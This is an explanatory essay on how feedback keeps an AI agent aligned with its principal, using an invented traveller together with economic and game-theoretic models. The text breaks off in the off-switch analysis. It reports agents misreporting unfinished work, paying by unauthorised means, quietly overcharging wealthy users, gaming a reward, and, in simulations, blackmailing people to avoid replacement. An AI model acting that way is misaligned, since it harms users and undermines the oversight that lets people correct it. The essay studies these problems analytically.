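# How alignment between a person and an AI agent is maintained over time through feedback

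## What it means to delegate to an AI agent and stay aligned with it

An AI agent is a computer system, now usually a large language model with tools, that takes actions on a person's behalf. For example, it can find a flight, pay for it and write to tell a client when the plane lands. The person who delegates the work is called the principal. Alignment here means how well the agent's actions, and the way it carries them out, match what the principal wants and has authorised. Some researchers expect good training and a clear instruction to secure alignment, while others think it needs signals and corrections for as long as the person and the agent work together.

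There is no agreed definition of an AI agent, as Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, acknowledges in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). The paper uses a practical definition, an AI system with tools that let it act, for instance by running code or sending messages. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* adds that agents perceive their surroundings and adapt to them with some autonomy. It reserves the term "agentic AI" for groups of coordinated agents that pursue larger goals over long periods with little supervision.

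An AI agent works by repeating the same few steps. The model reads text containing its instructions and the history so far, then writes either a reply or a request to use a tool. If it requests a tool, ordinary software runs the tool and appends the result, and the model reads the whole text again. The context window is the limit on how much text the model can read at once. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* reports that every model recalls details less accurately as the window fills. When a long job nears the limit, the software can have the model summarise the history and continue from the summary, but a summary that cuts too much loses details whose importance only becomes clear later. An agent therefore does not remember its principal's wishes as a human assistant would, and they have to be included in the text it reads each time.

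### How delegating differs from asking

Delegating a task to an AI agent means letting it choose and take the next action, and usually many more after that. Someone who only asks a chatbot a question still decides what to do with the answer, and can ignore it if it is poor.

*Interactive AI Alignment* (Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2023) traces part of the difficulty to a change in how people use computers. In older software, the user picks an operation, such as deleting a word or opening a page. With current AI, the user describes an outcome and the system works out the operations. The paper's example is the request "Write me a TODO app", which leaves open the programming language, the platform and most of the features. The system decides whatever the user leaves open, and when the request is for a trip, those decisions involve spending money.

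*Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) defines delegation as charging another with the fulfilment of one's goals. Delegation is useful when the agent has skill, knowledge or time that the principal lacks, but the agent can only use these if the principal leaves it some discretion. The same discretion lets the agent do harm when the two want different things. Korinek and Balwit identify three ways alignment can fail: the principal may misjudge her own goals, she may convey them badly, or the agent may turn well-conveyed goals into the wrong actions. They call alignment with the operator's goals "direct alignment" and distinguish it from "social alignment", which also takes into account everyone else the system affects. Whether feedback keeps an agent aligned with its principal is a question of direct alignment.

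### Ana and her agent

In an invented example, Ana is a consultant in Madrid who visits clients in several cities. She delegates her work travel and inbox to an AI agent from March until the autumn. She tells it to book trips for client meetings, keep each flight under €400, answer routine mail, and ask before accepting any invitation. The agent can read her calendar, search for flights, pay with the company card, and send mail in her name.

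Ana's first meeting is in Lyon at eleven, so the agent books the 6:10 flight, the cheapest that arrives in time. Ana sees the confirmation and dislikes the early departure. She may reply "nothing before seven, please", which is an explicit signal because she means it as feedback. Or she may switch to the 7:40 flight without comment. That is an implicit signal, because she doesn't mean it as feedback but the agent can infer that something was wrong. The agent picks a later departure for the next trip, Ana looks at that booking too, and the cycle repeats through the summer. In its simplest form, the feedback loop consists of instruction, action, observation, signal and adjustment. If the system stores "nothing before seven" for future trips, the remark becomes a standing instruction.

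Each link can fail. Ana sees the booking but not the thirty flights the agent passed over, one of which she would have preferred. Her signal may be ambiguous, since she might move a flight because she dislikes early mornings or because she has a call that day. The agent can also adjust too little or too much, for example by concluding from one changed booking that price no longer matters to her.

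A user can be content with a result and still have reason to object. Long and Chilton (2026), in *SPEAR*, describe an agent that finds the company payment account expired, pays for a flight with the user's personal card and reports only that the flight is booked. The user got the flight she asked for, but she had not authorised the agent to choose how to pay for it. The payment fell outside the agent's scope of authority, which is the set of actions the principal, here the user, has authorised. That set may be much smaller than the set of actions the agent is technically able to take.

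### Feedback before Ana arrives, and feedback from Ana

Developers had already trained the model inside Ana's agent with feedback before she gave it a task. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of which of its answers are better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow requests. They then collect human comparisons of its answers and use them to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people prefer. Finally, they adjust the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

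A reward function assigns a number to an outcome or an answer, with higher numbers for better ones. A policy is the rule by which a system chooses what to do in each situation; for a language model, it consists of the probabilities of the different things it might write next. According to *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025), RLHF turns people's rankings into a reward function, then makes preferred answers more probable and unfavoured ones less so. Lambert warns that the learned reward is at best a proxy for what people want, so developers have to limit how far they optimise the policy for it. He also describes RLHF as one part of today's post-training, alongside instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

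Ana's remark about early flights concerns only her, whereas the people who ranked answers during training did not know her, and what they taught the model applies to all its users. Her remark usually changes only the text the model reads, not the model's weights (the numbers that training sets), so it lasts as long as that text stays in the context window or in saved notes.

The timing differs too, because annotators judge an answer when they read it, before anyone has acted on it. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this matters with a browser extension that asked people to rate a chatbot conversation when it ended, and again when it detected a related event such as a booking confirmation. Over two weeks, eight participants produced 182 conversations, 71 of which received a second rating. Trust was the rating that changed, mostly downward,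 and participants attributed this to having checked other sources or reconsidered their options. With eight people and a p-value of 0.045, this is only weak evidence. Participants had also learned more about the advice by the second rating, and what they wanted may not have changed at all. Ana's judgement of the 6:10 flight will likewise be better informed once she has taken it.

### What can move between March and autumn

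Ana's preferences can change, which is called preference drift. In June she decides that she would rather be home for dinner than save €80, but the agent still follows the March instruction and keeps booking the cheap late return.

What the agent pursues can change while what Ana wants stays the same. Suppose that by June the software has summarised the history several times, and the latest summary omits "ask before accepting any invitation", so the agent starts accepting invitations without asking. This is goal drift, a departure from the goal or constraints that the principal set. It looks like the dinner problem to Ana, since in both cases the agent has done something she dislikes, but the remedies differ. She has to tell the agent something new about dinner, whereas she has already told it about invitations, so the system needs to recover that instruction.

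How closely Ana checks the agent's work can also change. In March she reads every draft before it goes out, and by June she skims a weekly list. On the day she stops reading drafts, the agent's behavior matches what she wants as well as it did before, but she becomes less likely to notice a mismatch and give feedback on it. This makes a falling number of corrections, the most obvious measure of success, hard to interpret, because it could mean that the agent has learned what she likes or that she has stopped looking.

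### Two answers

One view is that an agent stays aligned mainly through its training and a clear instruction. The model already tries to do what people ask, the Lyon booking exposed a gap in the instruction, and Ana filled it with one sentence. On this view, further feedback is needed only occasionally, to fix problems as they appear.

Anthropic's models improved a great deal between May and November 2025 on an alignment test described by Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at the company, in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026). In the test, one model tries to draw another into misbehaviour and a third judges the transcript. Leike calls the measure very imperfect but still the best available. He also reports that a modest amount of targeted training data reduced one class of harmful conduct by agents to roughly zero. Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026)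 gives a similar impression: more capable models have also been better aligned, including in following the developer's written specification, though not by enough to match the higher stakes. *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* predicts that models will accept correction if developers ask for that in training.

All of this concerns how models behave in general. The first answer applies to Ana only if her instruction covers what comes up and she continues to want what she asked for. A defender could reasonably reply that a capable model fills gaps sensibly because it knows a lot about what people tend to want, and that Ana can say so if she changes her mind. Many people work with a good travel agent this way.

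Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026) disputes the starting point. Drawing on experience with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, it describes models that stop early on large tasks, claim to have finished and play down what they skipped. It acknowledges that the tasks were unusually long and hard to check, and gives about 70% odds that the problem will be greatly reduced within a year. When asked whether it had completed the full instructions, the model typically admitted at once that it had not, so a single question from the principal revealed what the model's report had left out. Better training might make that question unnecessary, in line with the first answer.

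The other answer treats alignment as something people and agents keep doing. Long and Chilton define it as "the ongoing, interactive process through which humans and AI systems develop, maintain, and repair" a shared understanding, a suitable division of agency, and reliance that matches what the system can do. They contrast this with a "linear pipeline" in which developers collect feedback, train a model on it and deploy the result as aligned. They argue that people often do not know what they want until they see what the system produces, and that people change their goals and habits as they use it. Terry and colleagues had already shifted attention from aligning the model to letting the user align it during use on what to do, how to do it, and whether the result is right. Long and Chilton extend that scheme to five principles.

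Long and Chilton's paper argues from examples and older theories of human-computer interaction and reports no experiment. It also defines alignment as an ongoing process, which comes close to assuming that alignment has to be kept up. Defining alignment as a fit leaves open whether it does. The two sides agree on more than their slogans suggest. Long and Chilton call the training-centred view necessary, and nobody on the other side thinks that Ana should never correct her agent. They disagree about how much would go wrong, and how soon, if she stopped.

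### What would count as evidence

If the first answer is right and Ana checks as carefully in September as in March, her corrections should fall towards zero and stay there, and the few that remain should be things she could have said at the start. If the second is right, she should keep making a few corrections, many about things no one could have written down in March. The cleanest comparison would give two groups of people like Ana the same agent and the same instruction, have one group send no signals after the first month, and ask both to judge a sample of the agent's work in the autumn. The first answer would be well supported if the silent group's agents had strayed no further than the others.

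Testing a model alone cannot show whether a system is aligned in use. In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) write a deployed system's behaviour as B = f(M, S, C), where M is the model, S is the scaffolding around it (prompts, memory, tools, interface) and C is the context, including the users and the oversight. They imagine two clinics using the same model. One shows users the model's first reply to a question about a drug interaction, while the other makes the model ask about allergies and current medication first. The systems behave differently although M is identical, so no test of M can distinguish them. They therefore want each claim about alignment tied to the level its evidence comes from: the model, its single responses, the interaction with a user, or the deployment. Most benchmarks test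 single responses, and none of the eleven they audited scored whether an output helps the user check it.

The argument rules out a shortcut, but it does not show that alignment decays. A developer might get S right once, in a setting where C hardly changes, and that answer would hold for the whole system.

Records of real use are more direct evidence, but they are mixed. Anthropic found that among its own staff, interventions per session with Claude Code, its coding agent, fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while success on the hardest tasks doubled, as the first answer predicts. Yet across the product's users, people with more experience interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers. Neither comparison controls for how much people checked the agent's work. The reasons for interrupting are more informative, although Claude itself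 classified them. About 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction, and much of this could be ordinary repair. In 5%, the person changed the requirements in the middle of the task, which is the kind of case the second answer needs. That share is small, but a coding session gives people far less time to change their minds than Ana has over her spring and summer.

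## What principal-agent theory says about AI agents

When one person acts for another, the two usually want somewhat different things and know different things. Economists call the resulting difficulty the principal-agent problem, and they developed the theory of it for employees, managers and contractors. The theory is relevant to Ana's case because it separates what a principal can secure with a good initial agreement from what she can secure only by continuing to deal with the agent. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) uses both this theory and the common law of agency to analyse AI agents.

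### What the principal cannot see

Hidden action, or moral hazard, arises when the principal cannot observe what the agent does after taking on the work. An employee may work slowly when nobody is watching. Hidden information, or adverse selection, arises when, before the agreement, the agent knows something relevant that the principal does not. The seller of a used car, for example, knows whether it is faulty. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, adds non-verifiability, where both parties may know what happened but be unable to prove it to a court.

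Ana never sees the thirty flights her agent passed over, so the way it chose hers is a hidden action. When she signed up, she could not tell whether its model tends to cut corners on long jobs, which is hidden information.

Giving Ana a full record would be of limited help. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) points out that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached a decision, and that its weights are hard to interpret. Checking also takes time, and if it takes longer than doing the work herself, Ana saves no time by delegating.

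### Incentive pay and monitoring

A principal who cannot see an agent's effort can pay for results. Rauba and colleagues give the example of a mine owner who cannot tell whether his worker is digging hard. A good find is worth $2,000 and a poor one $500. The chance of a good find is two-thirds if the worker digs hard and one-third if he idles. Under a fixed wage, the owner pays nothing because the worker has no other job available, the worker idles, and the owner expects $1,000. If the owner instead pays $100 for a good find and nothing for a poor one, the worker digs hard and the owner expects about $1,433 after pay.

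The bonus has to be at least three times what the effort costs the worker, because digging hard only raises his chance of earning it from one-third to two-thirds. If the effort costs him $33, he receives $67 on average. Economists call the difference an agency rent, which the agent earns because the principal cannot watch him.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, describe a more drastic remedy. If the agent alone knows what a project will cost, and he is indifferent to risk and can afford to buy it, the principal can sell him the project. He then keeps all the returns, so he has every reason to choose well. The equivalent for an AI agent, they suggest, would be to give it the person's true utility function (a complete account of how much she values each outcome), which nobody knows how to write down.

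Paying for results does harm when only some of the results are measurable. A school that pays teachers by test scores gets more test practice and less teaching of creative problem-solving, so a flat salary may serve it better. The same problem arises with AI agents, which are not paid but can also optimise for the measurable part of a larger goal. In Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's example of a self-driving car, designers can easily reward a fast arrival but struggle to reward courtesy towards other drivers. They may have to weaken the reward for speed if courtesy is to have any effect.

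The principal can also monitor the agent, though this takes her time and can change how the agent works. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield discuss a model by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole in which an employee has less reason to investigate the options if a well-informed boss may overrule him, so the boss sometimes does better by staying uninformed. Ana has no such reason to stay uninformed, because searching is no burden to her agent.

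### Repeated dealing

Human agents also stay honest because they want more work. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy's *Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm* (2001) studies relational contracts, informal agreements that hold because both sides value the future relationship. *Theoretical Foundations of Relational Incentive Contracts* distinguishes this self-enforcement from external enforcement by courts and other third parties, and notes that almost all contracts rely on both.

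The condition for self-enforcement is short. Suppose that cheating once brings the agent a gain g, after which the principal ends the relationship for good. Let v be what the relationship is worth to him in each later period, over and above his next-best option. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight he gives to the next period compared with the present one; it is lower if he is impatient or expects the relationship to end anyway. The future is then worth δv + δ²v + δ³v and so on, which adds up to δv/(1 − δ). He has no reason to cheat if

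g ≤ δv / (1 − δ).

Suppose Ana uses a human travel agent, who earns €30 a month more from her than from another client. A hotel offers him €200 to put her in a worse room. If his discount factor δ is 0.9, his future extra earnings from Ana are worth €270 to him now, so he declines. If δ is 0.8, they are worth only €120, so he accepts. He also accepts if δ is 0.9 but Ana would notice only half the time, because his expected loss is then €135.

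Ana's AI agent earns nothing from her and loses nothing if she cancels, so v is zero and the condition becomes g ≤ 0. The agent stays faithful only if its training and instructions leave it nothing to gain from departing from her wishes, by whatever standard governs its choices. LaCroix similarly traces conflict to the agent's objectives. People bring their own values to a job, but an AI agent's objectives come from the people who program it, and LaCroix argues that conflict arises because they cannot specify those objectives completely and correctly.

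Feedback can therefore influence an AI agent only by informing it, as Ana's remark about early flights does, or by modifying it, as retraining does. The "reward" in reinforcement learning is a signal used to modify the model, not a payment to it.

A human travel agent who senses that Ana is unhappy may try harder before she says anything, because he fears losing her business. Her AI agent changes only if some sign of her displeasure appears in the text it reads or in its training data. The prospect of another year's work also makes the human agent's promise more credible, but not the AI agent's.

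Rauba and colleagues would object to setting v at zero for every model. They cite simulations in which Anthropic found that models from all the developers it tested sometimes blackmailed officials or leaked secrets when this was the only way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals. A system that acts to avoid replacement behaves as if continuing had some value for it. This would not reassure Ana, since an agent can also avoid replacement by hiding its mistakes. But the researchers left the models few alternatives, so the result is weak evidence about whether a booking agent acts in order to be renewed.

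### The company behind the agent

A more promising reply is that the developer has something to lose. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield observe that Google probably lost goodwill among consumers, advertisers, investors and employees when its photo software labelled black people as gorillas. The software itself lost nothing, but Google could change it. If the developer takes the agent's place in the inequality, v is positive, because Ana and many others pay for the service each month. The developer then has reason to collect complaints and act on them.

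This protects Ana only where she can notice a problem, and her subscription alone is worth little to a large company. The company also has its own goals. If hotels paid it a commission, it would profit from steering her towards them and would lose her subscription only if she found out. The company would then be a second principal, directing the same agent through training and through standing prompts that Ana never reads. LaCroix treats the number of principals as a separate source of misalignment, since a system can perform well and transparently and still serve one group at the expense of another.

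### Does the economic literature apply?

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has described a future in which capable systems pursue whatever is easy to measure, such as reported profit or a falling number of complaints, until people can no longer influence where society is heading. Hanson (2019) replied in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that the economics of agency does not support this fear. Economists have found that agency problems get worse when actions are better hidden, outcomes are noisier and agents can coordinate more easily, among other factors, but they have not found that smarter agents make them worse. Their models typically assume perfectly rational agents, and the losses in those models are still modest. Hanson asks readers to imagine a twelve-year-old monarch choosing advisers and doubts that the child would do better with less capable ones. He thinks anyone who claims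 that AI is a special case should have to argue for it.

Armstrong (2019), in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if*, gives examples of monarchs overthrown by their own agents. Edward V of England lost his throne, and probably his life, to his protector Richard III. Athitayawong, the ten-year-old king of Ayutthaya, reigned for 36 days before his main administrator deposed him. Armstrong argues that economists find modest losses because they study settings where institutions punish serious betrayal. If so, Hanson's argument depends on whether institutions or rivals can restrain powerful AI agents, which is a separate question.

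In the comments on Armstrong's post, one reader objected that a list of deposed children proves little unless advisers deposed child rulers more often than adult ones. Another remarked that a model in which every agent is perfectly rational cannot show what happens as agents become smarter, because their intelligence never varies. This second objection considerably weakens Hanson's main evidence. Most of these models also assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take.

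A reply under Hanson's post dismissed such complaints as generic excuses for ignoring a literature, and it is true that every model leaves something out. But in ordinary delegation, principals often don't know what their agents might do. The traveller in Long and Chilton's example had not imagined that her agent would pay with her personal card.

Armstrong's point about institutions applies to everyday tasks such as booking travel. A dishonest human travel agent can expect Ana to sue him or complain to his employer, which restrains him before he acts. Ana can complain to an AI company too, but her complaint affects the AI agent only if the company changes the agent. Courts and customs also help a human agent by settling what an instruction means in situations its wording doesn't cover.

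### Contracts with gaps

An incomplete contract does not specify what to do in every situation. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield contrast it with a complete contingent contract, an enforceable agreement that fixes the agent's reward for every action in every state of the world. Such a contract would align the agent perfectly, but people can rarely if ever write one, because they cannot foresee everything, careful drafting is expensive, and courts cannot check some facts. For example, an order for peas at a fixed price on a fixed day is incomplete, even if it looks complete, because it does not specify what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

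They argue that a reward function is incomplete in the same way, because its designers cannot think of every situation either, run short of time, and do not yet know how to teach a machine some goals. When OpenAI rewarded a system for scoring points in a boat-racing game, the system circled the targets that earned points and never finished the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that designers should expect such errors to be routine and plan for them. Ana's instruction to her agent has gaps for the same reasons.

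People leave some gaps in contracts on purpose. If they expect to learn more later, they may prefer to sign a short contract now and renegotiate it then. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare this to designers who plan to revise a reward. Ana could have spent a day in March listing acceptable departure times, airports and hotels, but she would have been guessing at preferences she would discover in one week of travel. So she has a reason to keep correcting the agent even if it never misbehaves and her tastes never change.

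Contracts between people work despite their gaps, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain why with an example from earlier work on AI accidents. A robot earns reward for carrying boxes across a room that is empty during training. Later, a vase stands in its path, and the robot knocks it over because the reward function does not cover vases. A person paid by the box would walk around the vase, even though her contract does not cover vases either, because she knows that she might have to pay for the damage, lose her job or feel ashamed.

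Lawyers call a contract's unwritten duties implied terms. Norms and institutions supply these terms, and both parties rely on them when they agree to a short contract. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution to alignment will need AI systems that can consult these norms and institutions. They do not want designers to build in one community's list of norms, because the right action depends on the setting. If a robot is carrying boxes of equipment that trauma patients urgently need, a vase in its path hardly matters, unless the patients hold the vase sacred.

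That argument dates from 2018, before developers had trained large language models on much of what people have written. A current model can usually predict that a person would walk around the vase. This supports the view that training and a clear instruction will be enough, but the model does not face the sanctions that give a human agent a reason to respect such implied terms.

### What happens when a gap stays open

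Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove how much harm an unfilled gap can cause. They describe the state of the world, s, by L attributes, each a number measuring something the person cares about. Her true utility U rises with every attribute. Limited resources impose a constraint C(s) ≤ 0, where C also rises with every attribute. Once resources are fully used, raising one attribute requires lowering another. Each attribute has a minimum value.

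The person gives the agent a proxy goal that covers only J of the L attributes the person cares about. The agent changes the world step by step and eventually pushes the proxy as high as the constraint allows. It lowers the omitted attributes only because they use resources that could raise the proxy. If the process settles, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum, because otherwise the agent could take a little more from one of them and raise the proxy further.

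That alone need not be a disaster. The main theorem gives the conditions under which it becomes one:

- For every level of utility u, the states that are feasible and give the person at least u form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad.
- At least one omitted attribute has a sufficiently low floor, so that things can get very bad before the agent runs out of room.

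Under these conditions, optimising any fixed proxy that rises with its attributes eventually brings true utility down to u or below, however low u is set. Neither a better algorithm nor a different choice of J attributes prevents this. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the result with a recommender system whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. When the proxy consists of revenue and engagement, utility rises at first, levels off and then falls quickly. Using any other pair of attributes as the proxy also ends in a loss of utility.

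An example with two attributes shows the mechanism. Let x be how cheap Ana's travel is and y how convenient, with x + y = 10. Her true utility is ln x + ln y, so each extra unit of either attribute matters less the more of it she has. Because ln 0 is undefined, the floor for y has to be just above zero. Ana tells the agent only to make travel cheaper. The agent starts at x = 3 and y = 7 and moves one unit a week from convenience to cheapness.

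| Week | (x, y) | True utility | Value of a little more x | Value of a little more y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (3, 7) | 3.04 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| 2 | (5, 5) | 3.22 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 4 | (7, 3) | 3.04 | 0.14 | 0.33 |
| 6 | (9, 1) | 2.20 | 0.11 | 1.00 |
| Just before 7 | (9.99, 0.01) | −2.30 | 0.10 | 100 |

The incomplete instruction works well for two weeks, because Ana has plenty of convenience and her travel is expensive. At (5, 5) she has gained all she can. If she reviews the agent's work then and tells it to stop, or to hold the balance, she keeps the whole gain. If she waits until week four, she is exactly as well off as when she started, and every later week leaves her worse off. The proxy improves every week, so an agent that reported only its savings would give her no warning.

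The harm in this example also depends on the theorem's conditions. If Ana valued cheapness and convenience as perfect substitutes, with utility x + y, her utility would be 10 at every point on the line and the agent could not harm her. If y could not fall below 4, perhaps because no airline on her routes flies at very bad hours, the agent would stop at (6, 4), where her utility is 3.18, higher than at the start. An incomplete instruction does her serious harm only when the omitted attribute can fall far and more of the other attribute cannot make up for the loss.

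### Revising the proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell then let the person step in at regular intervals to keep the proxy, replace it or switch the agent off. Without further assumptions, this doesn't help, because an agent could destroy a large amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy before the first review. The only safe choice would be to switch it off immediately. They therefore assume an efficient agent, which reduces an omitted attribute only as much as it must to raise the proxy.

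They also define the sensitivity of an attribute as the utility gained from a little more of it, divided by the resources used. In the example, every unit uses the same amount of resources, so the last two columns of the table are the sensitivities. If the proxy consists of the J most sensitive attributes, an efficient agent that raises the proxy also raises true utility, as long as the state stays close to where it began. If the person chooses a new proxy this way at each review, true utility is sure to keep rising until the J + 1 most sensitive attributes are equally sensitive. For Ana, that point is (5, 5).

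The guarantee holds only if the agent does not move the world out of the safe neighbourhood before the next review. If Ana checked every three weeks, she would find the agent at (6, 4), slightly past the best point. Telling it to pursue convenience alone for the next three weeks would take it back to (3, 7). A faster agent needs more frequent reviews, or a limit on how much it may change between them.

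Another remedy in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model is to forbid the agent from changing any attribute that the proxy omits. Every gain in the proxy is then a real gain. In Ana's case, this rule would prevent the agent from acting at (3, 7), because it cannot make travel any cheaper there without changing convenience. In theory, revising the proxy while holding the omitted attributes fixed combines the two remedies and leads to the best possible state, but designers would first have to find a way to implement both.

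This is the clearest formal argument that feedback over time can achieve what no fixed incomplete goal can. It assumes that the person sees the whole state at each review, knows which attributes matter most to her at that moment, and never changes her underlying utility. The first assumption is less plausible when she can't observe some of the agent's actions. The argument also assumes an agent that optimizes one proxy without limit, whereas a language model booking a flight makes a few choices, stops, and fills in much that the instruction leaves out. How well it fills in those details needs to be tested experimentally.

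### An agent that knows too much

*Et Tu, Brute?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, September 2026) tested how personal agents choose when they know a lot about their users. It used 32 artificial users who differed in finances, employment, health, recent life events and neighbourhood, but had the same first name and made the same kinds of request, such as "I have a meeting in Chicago". Thirteen models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Qwen families recommended flights, health insurance and doctoral programmes in computer science, choosing five options from a fixed list of 200 in each domain. The researchers varied how much each model could learn about the user, from nothing to a full profile or inbox, across 14 conditions and 325,000 trials.

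Eight of the thirteen models recommended more expensive options to wealthier users in every domain with usable data, although no one had told the models to consider wealth. Claude Opus 4.8 had the largest gap, at $198 on flights and $284 a month on insurance; GPT-5.5 had gaps of $92 and $122. Compared with recommendations made without personal information, wealthy users' flights cost $85 more and poorer users' flights cost $51 less.

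Some wealthy people do prefer a better seat, so these gaps alone do not show that the agents failed anyone. The gaps are harder to excuse when the user asked for the cheapest option. In those cases, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to poorer ones. The gap was only about $20 for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and the models rarely mentioned that they had weighed anything besides price. A user who saw only the recommendations would have had no reason to complain, which makes this what economists call a hidden action.

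These models earned nothing from an expensive ticket, so the economists' usual explanation for such behaviour, a conflict of interest like that of a travel agent on commission, does not fit. Priyanshu and colleagues call the pattern "adversarial delegation" but do not assume that the models have intentions. They suspect that a model that has formed a picture of its user interprets "cheapest" as cheap for someone with that much money. In the language of contracts, the model adds an implied term that the user never accepted. A comment under Hanson's post describes an earlier result of this kind from *Of Models and Tin-Men* (2023), in which Phelps and Ranson reported that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 overrode their principals' objectives in a simple shopping task.

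Clearer information reduced the gap, which no threat or bonus could have done. When the user set a numerical maximum price, the gap fell close to zero for most of the capable models, with Gemini 2.5 Flash again the exception. Ana's €400 limit is this kind of instruction, so the agent should follow it more closely than a request to keep costs down.

The effect of withholding information depended on which information was withheld. Blocking users' financial details mostly reduced the gaps on flights to between $10 and $20, while blocking their employment details left most of the gap in place and widened GPT-5.5's gap on insurance by 40%. Models that could read only emails also inferred wealth. Claude Opus 4.8 had a gap of $248 on flights after opening two emails and $59 with the full inbox, perhaps because financial messages made up a smaller share of the full inbox.

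The users and the lists of options were artificial, and each trial consisted of a single request, so no user could object to the first recommendation. A real user could have replied that she meant the cheapest flight on the list, and the study does not show how many of the models would then have complied, or remembered the correction for the next trip. It also does not establish whether the agent had any good reason to think that richer users who expressed no preference about price wanted to spend more.

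## How an agent can infer what its principal wants

Ana's agent can fill some gaps in her instruction by treating her actions, such as moving a flight, as evidence of what she wants. Since 2016, researchers have worked out mathematically how much an agent can learn this way, and when its uncertainty gives it a reason to accept correction.

### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the problem its standard form, a game between a person and an AI agent that researchers now usually call an assistance game. It has these parts:

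- The state of the world, s, which both players see.
- A set of actions for each player. Each sees what the other does.
- A rule that gives the probability of the next state, given the present state and both actions.
- A reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which depends on the state, the person's action a_H, the agent's action a_R, and a parameter θ (theta) that describes what the person wants. Only the person knows θ.
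- A starting probability distribution over states and values of θ, which both players know, and a discount factor for later rewards.

In an assistance game, the person and the agent both receive the person's reward, so they have no conflict of interest. The economic models of the last section combined such a conflict with hidden information. An assistance game still has hidden information, but the principal is the one who holds it.

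An older method, inverse reinforcement learning, also infers a reward function from behaviour, but it assumes that the person acts as if nobody were learning from her. For example, someone who makes coffee efficiently teaches the task poorly, because she never shows where the spare beans are. In an assistance game, the person benefits if the agent understands what she wants, so she has a reason to teach it.

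The paper's example of office supplies shows how much this can matter. A person makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and the agent then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to her and a staple 0.51. Working alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. An agent that sees this and assumes she is working alone learns only that she prefers staples. If every value of θ was equally likely beforehand, the agent now estimates that a paperclip is worth 0.25 to her and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.02, but an agent that understands why makes 50 of each, worth 50.

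Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also prove that the agent can play its part in an optimal strategy without the full history, knowing only the current state and its belief about θ (the probability it gives each possible value). The games are still hard to solve. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduced the computation exponentially and removed the need to assume a perfectly rational person. In the larger games that could then be solved, the person taught and the agent interpreted her actions as teaching.

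The original definition makes θ static, so the person wants the same thing throughout the game.

### Why uncertainty gives an agent a reason to accept correction

An agent told to fetch coffee cannot do so if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to disable its off switch, even if being off makes no other difference to it. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) uses an earlier definition of a corrigible agent as one that "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention".

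*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when an agent would leave its off switch alone without a special rule telling it to. The agent can act at once without consulting the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the agent off.

In an invented example, Ana's agent is considering booking her a non-refundable direct flight. If she values convenience over price, the ticket is worth €60 more to her than it costs. If she doesn't, it leaves her €100 worse off. The agent thinks there is a 70% chance that she values convenience more. Booking at once is then worth 0.7 × 60 − 0.3 × 100 = €12 on average, and doing nothing is worth zero. If the agent proposes the flight first and Ana judges correctly, she accepts only when it is good for her, so proposing it is worth 0.7 × 60 = €42 on average. The agent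 prefers to propose the flight because Ana's refusal would reveal that booking it would be a mistake.

The theorem generalises this to any case where the person always chooses correctly. Waiting is then never worse than the other options, and it is strictly better whenever the agent gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad. The advantage depends on her decision carrying information about the action's value. If the agent models her decision as a random event, like a lightning strike that cuts the power, waiting gives it no advantage.

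But people make mistakes, so the result depends on how confident the agent is. The table shows how much better waiting is than booking at once in the same example, first if Ana always judges correctly and then if she chooses wrongly one time in ten.

| Agent's belief that Ana values convenience | Gain from waiting if Ana never errs | Gain from waiting if Ana errs one time in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | €30.00 | €22.80 |
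| 90% | €10.00 | €3.60 |
| 99% | €1.00 | −€5.04 |
| 100% | €0.00 | −€6.00 |

Above about 94%, an agent that cares only about Ana's interests would book without consulting an Ana who sometimes errs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a general formula for the case where the agent's belief about the action's value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The incentive to wait is

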